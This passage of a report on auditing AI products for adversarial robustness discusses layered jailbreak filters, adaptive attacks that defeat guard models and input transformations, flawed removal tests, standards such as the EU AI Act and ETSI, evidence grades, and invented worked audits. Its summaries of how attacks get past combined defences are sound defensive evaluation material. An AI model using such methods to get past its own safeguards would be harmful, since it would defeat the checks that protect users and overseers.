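| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

These percentages, which range from 18% to 96%, correspond to the 60% in the example above. An auditor who tried only images made for Feinman's detector might have concluded that the three detectors complemented each other well, but an attack on all three at once still worked.

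The experiments used about 100 small images from each of two standard datasets. The combinations did force the attacker to make larger changes, which could protect some images under a fixed perturbation budget. The study therefore suggests that several weak defences may add far less protection than their number implies, not that combining defences is useless. *ATHENA* (2020) argues more optimistically that a large and varied set of transformations can succeed where two or three fail, because different transformations stop different attacks. An auditor can accept that as a reason to build such a system, but should still require a test that attacks the combined vote.

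### What combinations achieve in text systems

The broadest recent comparison is Luo and Han's *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which began with 19 jailbreak attacks and 15 defences for text models. They ran the 19 on six undefended models and kept five effective and varied attacks. They then discarded the defences that most damaged ordinary answers, tested the rest alone and in groups, and combined the best groups from different stages, such as input and output filters. An attack counted as successful if any attempt within a fixed number of queries worked.

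No defence was best in every respect, and single defences reduced attack success by 2% to 80%. The strongest recommended combination reduced it by 97.4%. This is a relative figure, so an attack that used to succeed on 90% of requests would still succeed on about 2%. The combination also lowered a measure of answer quality by 9.2%, added 2.16 seconds per answer and needed guard models with 43 billion parameters in total. A smaller pair of input filters reduced attack success by 86.7% with no measurable delay.

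Luo and Han also report how each filter did alone, so one can check the independence assumption. WildGuard left 20.1% of the original attack success and Prompt Guard left 46.0%. If they had failed independently, the pair would have left 9.2%, but it left 13.3%. The same calculation for larger groups gives:

| Combination | Attack success left if independent | Attack success left in the test |
|---|---|---|
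| Two input filters | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Three input filters | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Four output filters | 2.7% | 12.4% |
| Two input and two output filters | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The combined defences worked, but attack success was still 1.4 to 4.7 times what multiplying the individual defences' figures would predict. Some of this gap arises because the figures are averages over attacks of different strength, which is a good reason not to multiply them.

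The results held up on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where the recommended combinations cut attack success by 85% to 100%. The combinations also blocked 1.2% to 8.0% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, up from none without the defences. For an auditor, the main weakness is that Luo and Han chose their attacks using undefended models, which they acknowledge may miss attacks that target a particular defence. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a layered pipeline on one set of harmful requests and found that stock attacks had a 0% success rate, while an attack designed for layers succeeded 71% of the time.

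CASCADE is therefore good evidence that combining filters helps against known attacks. It is weak evidence about an attacker who studies the combination.

### Crediting a result to one component

A developer often supports a layered claim by switching off one defence at a time and counting how many more attacks succeed. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, show how misleading such a removal test can be. They examined a gateway that their own group had built to screen text before it reaches an AI agent's tools. Early stages decide the clear cases and send borderline ones to a classifier. The test used 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, and 7,453 reached the classifier. The team then altered the system in several ways:

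| Change to the system | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Classifier off, its inputs passed on as allowed | 674 |
| Classifier off, its inputs left unresolved, so that most stay blocked | 135 |
| Classifier off, the gateway's own fallback in use | 12 |
| Classifier's verdict fixed at "malicious" | 12 |
| Classifier's verdict fixed at "benign" | 140 |
| Stronger classifier in the same place | 16 |
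| Same stronger classifier in an earlier stage | 1,015 |

The first three rows all describe switching off the same classifier, but the largest figure is 56 times the smallest. The figures differ only because the inputs it would have classified are handled differently. When the team instead kept the classifier in place and fixed its verdict, they found that it could affect at most 152 decisions. All 152 inputs were attacks, so no classifier in that position could have done better than one that always returned "malicious".

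The classifier had so little influence because 96.8% of the inputs that reached it were attacks, and the gateway's rules blocked almost all of them regardless of the classifier's output. The team also repaired a fault that had made the classifier perform worse than chance on these inputs. The repair made it a useful classifier, but the gateway as a whole then caught slightly fewer attacks.

Removal tests are not always this unreliable. In a simulated gateway built from public classifiers, where the borderline cases were a fairly even mix of attacks and harmless prompts, removing the classifier and fixing its verdict had effects of similar size. But an auditor can't tell whether a removal test is reliable without also fixing the verdict. Of the 19 layered defences in the team's sample, 16 had evaluations that measured contributions by removing or isolating parts. None fixed a verdict, and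 only one fully stated what happened to the removed part's inputs.

This study and CASCADE both concern text, so their percentages are not evidence about altered images or audio. But the problem with removal tests comes from how stages pass inputs to one another, and ListingCheck also has a stage that does this. Suppose that out of 500 attacked items, the system labels 8 "allowed" and sends 60 to a human reviewer. Attack success rises from 1.6% to 13.6% if "no human review" means those 60 go on sale, but stays at 1.6% if it means the system blocks them, so the developer could choose whichever figure suited its argument.

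### What to require of a layered claim

The auditor should first require results for the whole system, from attackers who know about every layer and attack all the layers together within the claim's limits. Each filter adds false alarms, so the auditor also needs the whole system's error rate on ordinary listings.

The auditor should then test the system with each defence removed in turn, to find out which ones contribute. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ask that every such test report what share of the inputs reaching that stage were attacks, how many inputs the stage could release, what happened to those inputs after it was removed, and the results with its verdict fixed each way. The testers should also repeat the attack search for each version, because an image designed to get past five layers may be less effective against the remaining four than one designed for those four alone.

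Finally, the auditor should assume that each defence in turn has been defeated. For a filter, this means fixing its verdict at "harmless" while the rest of the system keeps running. For a random transformation, it means keeping it but telling the testers in advance which settings it will draw. For the main model, it means fixing its label at "allowed", so only the other defences can stop an item.

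Testing the system with its filter disabled addresses the concern that one discovery will void the certificate. A real attacker has to use part of the permitted change to fool the filter, but in this test the attacker can use all of it against the rest of the system. If attack success still stays below the limit, a later discovery against that filter alone shouldn't make the claim false. Defences that share an encoder or a base model should count as one and be disabled together.

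Invented results for ListingCheck, given as 95% upper bounds on attack success, might look like this:

| Version tested | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Whole system | 0.9% |
| Robust encoder replaced with an ordinary one | 6% |
| Model's label fixed at "allowed" | 30% |
| Image filter fixed at "harmless" | 1.5% |
| Title filter fixed at "harmless" | 1.7% |
| Both filters fixed at "harmless" | 4% |

The claim would still hold if a newly discovered attack beat only one of the filters, but not if it beat both filters or the model. If the filters share a base model, the developer should replace one of them. The auditor could still certify the claim, since the whole system meets the limit, but should state on the certificate that the claim depends on the model and its encoder. Advertising this product as having three layers of protection would mislead buyers.

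The upload cap is worth testing in the same way. It is a useful layer because altering a photograph cannot change the upload count, so the cap fails for different reasons from the neural networks.

### Which claims one defence can support

A mathematical guarantee can support a claim within the proof's terms. Robust training can support a claim about one type of change, such as pixel changes up to 4/255, at the level of robustness that remains under independent adaptive attack. For current vision-language models, that level is probably too low for most buyers. An input transformation can support a claim about attackers who do not know about it, but for attackers who do, it can support a claim only about the gain that remains under an attack designed to defeat it.

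A defence that handles only pixel changes can't support ListingCheck's full claim. The developer could narrow the claim to those changes, or add defences against printed words, objects and misleading titles and test all the defences together. The second option is better for the marketplace because a seller whose pixel changes fail can easily switch to written words.

A single defence can't support a claim that the system will stay protected after someone breaks that defence. Several defences together can support that claim for one failure at a time, if test results stay within the limit when each defence in turn is assumed defeated. Neither design can support a claim that the system resists every kind of altered input, because no one can list all the attacks the claim would have to cover.

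## Granting, limiting and withdrawing a certificate

After testing, the auditor must decide what statement the attack results, error bounds and any mathematical guarantee support. Current laws and standards give little guidance. Several require AI systems to resist adversarial inputs, but the main ones set no maximum attack success rate, and none clearly requires testing with attacks designed against the product's own defences.

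### What current laws, standards and schemes require

The EU AI Act is the only clearly binding instrument among them. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, they must include measures against adversarial examples, the Act's term for adversarial inputs. The Act does not quantify an appropriate level or specify how to attack a system to check it. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, should supply these details. They were still awaiting approval when AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, wrote its non-binding guide to assessment under the Act.

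The EU has also postponed the requirements for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The National Law Review reported a new date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

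Even then, only some high-risk systems will need an outside assessor. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu criticise the Act for relying on procedures from other EU product laws. They argue that the resulting risk classification doesn't adequately account for risks specific to AI, and question whether several of the procedures suit AI systems.

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international standard on the robustness of neural networks. Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026), in *Review of EU and international standards*, searched 886 published and draft standards for an EU-funded project on AI in settings such as drones and vehicles, and chose only the two parts of this standard for detailed study. They describe Part 1 as background on existing methods and list it as optional for the AI Act. Part 2 covers ways of measuring how a network responds to altered inputs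 but, according to its full title, only by formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs. Both parts concern the neural network, so an auditor would still have to test the product around it. An ETSI report on security testing for machine-learning components, also on the project's list, states that testers must check how a component works with the rest of the system, but mostly leaves out that subject.

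The European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI EN 304 223, 2025) requires developers and operators to design and build AI systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks". It requires security testing before release but only recommends that the testers be independent. It does not specify which attacks to run, what the attacker is assumed to know, or what result counts as withstanding an attack. Under this wording, a developer could meet the testing requirement by running a fixed set of attacks in-house.

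The ETSI standard requires developers to manage the security risks of functions that a product doesn't need. Its example is a multimodal model in a product that uses only one kind of input. A company whose assistant never needs sound could disable audio to prevent attacks through it. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, but it is voluntary for companies unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

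India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, published audit guidelines on 4 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026), they sort AI systems into four risk tiers using eight factors, including how serious the possible harm is and whether it can be reversed. A company can't get a lower tier just by pointing to its existing defences, and missing information doesn't justify a low score. Moderate-risk systems need an independent audit at least once a year. High-risk systems also need security testing, and critical ones need continuous monitoring.

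Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* adds that critical systems need a yearly red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker. A company needs another audit within three months if it receives an unsatisfactory opinion or at least two critical findings. Neither account mentions attacks designed against a product's own defences, or a maximum attack success rate. The guidelines' legal force is also uncertain, because they use mandatory language but don't state their legal basis, their effective date or the consequences of ignoring them.

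The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three assessment schemes on 14 October 2026. The first follows the AI Act's procedure for high-risk biometric systems, but BSI does not yet have the official designation it needs to issue the Act's formal certificates, so for now the scheme only helps companies prepare. The second tests finished applications built on language models, as a robustness audit should, but the measures Biometric Update lists (correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and summary quality) do not include an adversarial test. The third assesses how well a company manages the risks of one product, and successful companies receive a certificate and BSI's "Mark of Trust". Nothing in the description suggests that the product must undergo adversarial testing first.

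| Instrument | Force | What is assessed | Attacks designed against the defence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems, from December 2027 for Annex III uses | System | Not specified | "Appropriate level", with no number |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Voluntary | Neural network | No requirement reported | None reported |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | System and some company practices | Not required | None |
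| CERT-In guidelines | Unclear | System and its governance | No requirement reported; yearly red-team exercises for critical systems | No success rate; new audit after two critical problems |
| BSI, biometric systems | Preparation for the AI Act | System and quality management | None reported | As in the AI Act |
| BSI, language-model applications | Voluntary | Finished application | None listed | None reported |
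| BSI, product risk management | Voluntary | Risk management of one product | None listed | None reported |

A buyer who sees a certificate under one of these instruments therefore can't assume that anyone tried to defeat the product's defences. An auditor who wants to certify adversarial robustness needs further rules about evidence.

### Grades of evidence

The grades below are a synthesis of the research on attacks and defences. They are not an existing standard, and no certification body uses them.

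| Grade | Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| E | The developer's own static results | "The developer reports that the system resisted these attacks." No certificate |
| D | An independent static test of the deployed system, using a fixed collection of attacks | "The system resisted this collection of attacks on this date." A test report, but no certificate |
| C | Independent tests of the deployed system with strong standard and transferred attacks, made without regard to the defence | "The evidence supports a success rate of at most X% for attackers who use these methods and do not know about the defence." |
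| B | Adaptive attacks with an important gap, for example because the developer ran them or the testers attacked a copy of the product | "Testers who knew about the defence succeeded in X% of cases", followed by the gap. No certificate for the deployed system |
| A | Independent adaptive attacks on the deployed system, by software and skilled people, with the upper error bound within the claimed limit | "The evidence supports a success rate of at most X% for attackers with this access, knowledge and effort", with the version and an expiry date |
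| P | A mathematical guarantee for the deployed system, after an independent check of the proof's conditions and the code | "For at least X% of the test images, no change smaller than R alters the correct answer", with the measure of distance and the confidence level |

Grade P has its own letter because it does not belong at the top or bottom of the scale. Within its radius, a proof is stronger evidence than grade A testing, but grade A can also cover printed notes and larger changes if the testers tried them.

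Each grade applies to one part of a claim. A product might have grade A evidence for pixel changes, grade D for printed words and none for planted instructions. A certificate covering all three would need evidence at the required grade for each. The auditor should also treat failures differently from passes. The developer's own static test would earn only grade E if the product passed, but it refutes the claim if the product fails often enough.

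### A worked audit of an insurance assistant

In this invented case, a motor insurer wants to buy an assistant that reads customers' photographs of damaged cars and either approves a repair payment or passes the case to an employee. The assistant blurs every photograph by a random amount before the model processes it, to disrupt adversarial inputs. The developer claims that a customer who knows about the blur and changes each pixel value by up to 4/255 can get a payment for an undamaged car in less than 5% of cases.

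The AI Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not the handling of motor claims. The Act therefore probably doesn't require an outside assessment, and the insurer orders one itself.

The testers take 500 photographs of undamaged cars, alter them using a strong attack on the model without its blur, and submit them to the complete product. The assistant approves payment for 15 of them (3.0%), with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 4.9%. The claim seems to pass because the entire interval is below 5%, but a sixteenth approval would have pushed the upper end just above that limit.

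The arithmetic is correct, but the test used the wrong attacker, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. With 150 successes in 5,000 photographs, the interval would narrow to about 2.5% to 3.5%, but it would still apply only to attackers who ignore the blur.

The testers attack the same 500 photographs again, this time searching for changes that still work after the blur and averaging over its random settings. The assistant approves payment for 205, including the 15 from the first test. The rate is 41%, with an interval of about 37% to 45%. Thirty-six successes would have been enough to put the entire interval above 5%.

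Before rejecting the claim, the auditor confirms that the changes stay within 4/255, that people still see an undamaged car, and that the images also fool the system when someone uploads them through an ordinary customer account. If all this is true, the claim fails. More tests can't change this result, because a new attack can only add to the photographs that customers can exploit. A customer would use the better method, so the auditor should not pool the two tests into a single rate of 22%, even if the developer suggests it.

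The developer could withdraw the original claim and ask for a narrower statement. The auditor could sign this one:

> Testers altered 500 photographs of undamaged cars by up to 4/255 per pixel value without accounting for the assistant's blur. Version 3.1 approved payment for 15 of them (3.0%, 95% interval 1.7% to 4.9%). This result applies only to customers who use the tested method and do not know about the blur. When testers accounted for the blur, the assistant approved payment for 205 of the same photographs (41%, 95% interval 37% to 45%). The product does not meet a 5% limit for customers who know about the blur.

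The last two sentences have to stay, because a buyer who saw only the 3.0% figure would badly misjudge the product. The auditor also couldn't certify 45% as the limit for every customer who knows about the blur, because a better search might succeed on more photographs.

Even without a more robust model, the insurer could make the product safe enough to use by requiring an employee to approve every payment above £200 and showing the employee the original photograph before the assistant's verdict. The new claim would be that no altered photograph can trigger a payment above that limit without human approval. The auditor could check the payment rule in the code and try to get around it. A separate test would have to measure how often employees accept a false verdict from the assistant, because employees who merely confirm its verdicts add little protection.

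### Expiry and re-test triggers

Attack methods improve even when a product stays the same, so a certificate based on attack tests needs an expiry date. Little direct evidence shows how long such a certificate should last. CERT-In's guidelines call for yearly audits of moderate-risk systems, while Gray Swan ran its competition on planted instructions four times between April and August 2026. One year seems a reasonable maximum, with a shorter period for products that people attack often. A mathematical guarantee doesn't weaken as attacks improve, so a certificate based on one can last until the system or the conditions of the proof change.

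Some events should prompt a new test before the expiry date:

| Event | What to test again | Certificate in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| New model, including a supplier's update | The whole claim, with attacks designed for the new model | Does not cover the new version |
| Changed preprocessing | New attacks designed for the changed step, and accuracy on ordinary inputs | Does not cover the new configuration |
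| Changed filter, standing instructions or upload limit | Every part of the claim that depends on it | Suspended for those parts |
| Newly published attack | That attack, after testers have adapted it to the product | Valid for a short fixed period, then suspended if nobody has tested it |
| Leak of a secret on which the claim relies | Attacks that use the secret | Suspended at once |
| Signs of successful attacks by real users | The same method on the original test items | Suspended if it appears to work often |

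ETSI's baseline standard supports part of this list. It recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, and it requires them to reconsider threats whenever they add or change a setting. People may disagree about which updates are "major", so the auditor and developer should agree in advance which changes cannot affect the claim. Otherwise a company that updates its app every week would either constantly lose its certificate or decide for itself which updates matter.

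Retesting with old attack images after a change to preprocessing can easily mislead a tester. The old images can show that the change fixed nothing, but not that it fixed the problem. Suppose the insurance developer replaces the blur with compression and uploads the 205 successful photographs again. Only 12 of them still work, so the success rate on the 500 photographs appears to have fallen from 41% to 2.4%. But the testers designed those photographs to survive blurring, and photographs designed to survive compression might still succeed, as they did in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

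The buyer needs a way to notice such changes. ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes (short digital fingerprints) for model components they make available to others. The auditor can list the fingerprints of the model, the preprocessing code and the standing instructions on the certificate. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the buyer has no file to check and has to rely on version labels and regular tests of the model's behaviour.

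### Continuous auditing

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) describes how to keep an assessment up to date between full audits. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining. The AI Act doesn't require this method, but according to the specification, future harmonised standards will probably call for continuous assessment.

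The company collects the requirements that apply to one AI system. For each requirement, it identifies the risks and chooses what to measure, how to measure it and what threshold the result must meet. Software then gathers evidence such as logs and test results, compares it with the thresholds and reports whether the system still conforms. This cycle runs on a schedule, whenever the company deploys a new model, and after events such as a drop in performance or a security anomaly. If the results miss the thresholds, the company or its assessor must revoke or adjust the system's status. A certification body could receive the evidence directly and update, renew or revoke its certificate automatically. ETSI calls this a "living certificate".

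Several of the rules suit robustness audits well. The company has to justify each threshold by the system's intended use, so the insurer's developer would have to explain why 5% is acceptable for payments. The company also has to identify the sources of uncertainty in its measurements. If a testing tool contains AI, the assessment must account for the tool's uncertainty, which would cover an automated judge that misses successful attacks. A developer can also include a supplier's assessment results in its own, and so learn when a component loses its status.

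But using software to repeat a fixed test against a threshold doesn't make it an adaptive attack. If the insurer's developer submitted the first set of altered photographs every night for a year, the system would pass each time, but the developer would learn nothing about customers who design their changes around the blur. ETSI's two worked examples cover personal data leaks and changes in the data behind demand forecasts, so they don't show how to handle an attacker who responds to the defence.

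The company under audit usually defines the measurements, runs the software and supplies the evidence. An outside auditor may verify or formally accept the company's choices. For a robustness claim, this arrangement would let the company choose attacks that its product already resists. The auditor should therefore choose the attacks and keep some of the test inputs secret.

Continuous auditing can still support a certificate if the required measurements include adaptive tests. Attack software can run a new search after each release, and outside testers can attack the product several times a year. The certificate should lapse if the certification body has received no new adaptive test result by the deadline, even if every automated check passes.

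The automated checks also can't detect a new publication. The insurer's logs won't change just because researchers have published an attack on random blurring. Someone therefore has to follow the research and decide whether each new method could apply to the product.

Logs from real use help detect attacks that are already happening. ETSI's baseline standard requires operators to record system and user actions, but only recommends that they analyse the records. A lack of alarms is weak evidence that no attack has succeeded, because a successful attack on the insurance assistant looks like an ordinary approved payment. Suppose one approval in 10,000 results from an altered photograph and employees recheck 1,000 random approvals a month. They have about a 10% chance of finding one in any month, and a 37% chance of finding none in ten months. They would do better to examine suspicious cases,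 such as a customer who uploads many nearly identical photographs or an image that leads to different answers before and after blurring.

### Suspension and withdrawal

A single successful attack disproves a finding that nobody can misuse the product, but it doesn't necessarily disprove a claim that allows some failures. For example, one fraudulent payment doesn't disprove a claimed failure rate of less than 5%, but it gives the auditor a method to try on the original test items.

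Suppose the developer improves the insurance assistant, and a new audit with adaptive attacks finds 9 successes in 500 photographs. The auditor issues a certificate. Six months later, researchers publish a new attack, which testers adapt to the product. It succeeds on 14 photographs, 10 of which had survived every earlier attack, so customers can exploit 19 of the 500. That is a rate of 3.8%, with an interval from about 2.3% to 5.9%. The evidence no longer supports a limit of 5%, although it doesn't show that the claim is false.

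With 500 photographs, the auditor could use these rules:

| Photographs beaten by any attack so far | Conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | The evidence still supports the claim | Keep the certificate |
| 16 to 35 | The evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim | Suspend the certificate and test more photographs |
| 36 or more | The evidence refutes the claim | Withdraw the certificate |

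The auditor should write the rules into the certificate before anyone knows the results. This prevents the developer from arguing for a higher limit after a bad test and the auditor from quietly protecting a client. Other grounds for withdrawal should include false information from the developer and failure to report a known successful attack. ETSI's baseline standard requires developers and operators to publish a policy that outsiders can use to report vulnerabilities.

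Software can safely suspend a certificate when a test fails or a fingerprint no longer matches, since the worst outcome is an unnecessary interruption. It shouldn't be able to restore one without human approval. The product would have passed an automated check at 2.4% using the old photographs, which stopped working after the change from blur to compression, and a living certificate might have become valid again while the product was still vulnerable.

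Buyers also need to know when a certificate's status changes. The certification body should keep a public register that gives the product version, the claim, the current status and the date of each change. The body can report that a new attack defeated the claim without publishing a method that customers could copy. Under CERT-In's three-month period for a fresh audit, auditors could find critical weaknesses in a product in January and return in April. People could rely on an incorrect certificate until then unless the auditor suspends it immediately.

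### The objection that nothing would pass

A developer could reasonably complain that almost no product can achieve grade A, given how many promising defences researchers have broken. ETSI acknowledges in its baseline standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after companies apply controls.

If strict auditors refuse nearly every application, developers may stop paying for serious tests and instead buy an easier certificate for their management procedures. The cost of testing could also exclude small companies. CERT-In allows simpler assessments for some lower-risk systems from small firms, but according to Hindustan Times it makes no such allowance for high-risk or critical ones.

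Grade A requires good evidence for whatever rate the developer claims. This objection would be strong if the grade instead required every product to resist nearly every attack. A developer could claim a limit of 50% if the tests supported it, which might be enough for software that sorts holiday photographs, although no insurer should accept it for payments. A developer can also make a narrower promise that depends less on the model, such as human approval for large payments. Strict evidence rules would mainly prevent developers from certifying broad claims about the model's own resistance. Nobody has tested a set of commercial products against such rules, so the share that would pass is unknown, but for broad claims it is probably small.

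False assurance can also cost money. Suppose 1,000 customers attack the insurance assistant and each success costs £800. An insurer that relied on the 3% rate would expect to lose £24,000, but if the true rate were 41%, the expected loss would be £328,000. The insurer might lose even more if it stopped checking payments by hand because of the certificate. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more after validation by an outside organisation. BSI sells such validation, and the survey did not measure behaviour. Still, the result suggests that a certificate can increase trust even if the evidence behind it is weak.

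When an auditor refuses a certificate, the buyer loses some information, but the auditor can replace most of it by publishing the test results. A false certificate gives the buyer a reason to stop looking for weaknesses. Strict rules are therefore better, provided that auditors also publish useful reports on products that fall short of grade A.

Narrow claims can still mislead people who notice only the word "certified". An auditor should refuse to certify a claim that leaves out an easy attack that ordinary customers could carry out, even if the claim is true. The contract should also forbid the developer from advertising the certificate without naming the attackers it covers, the tested version and the expiry date.
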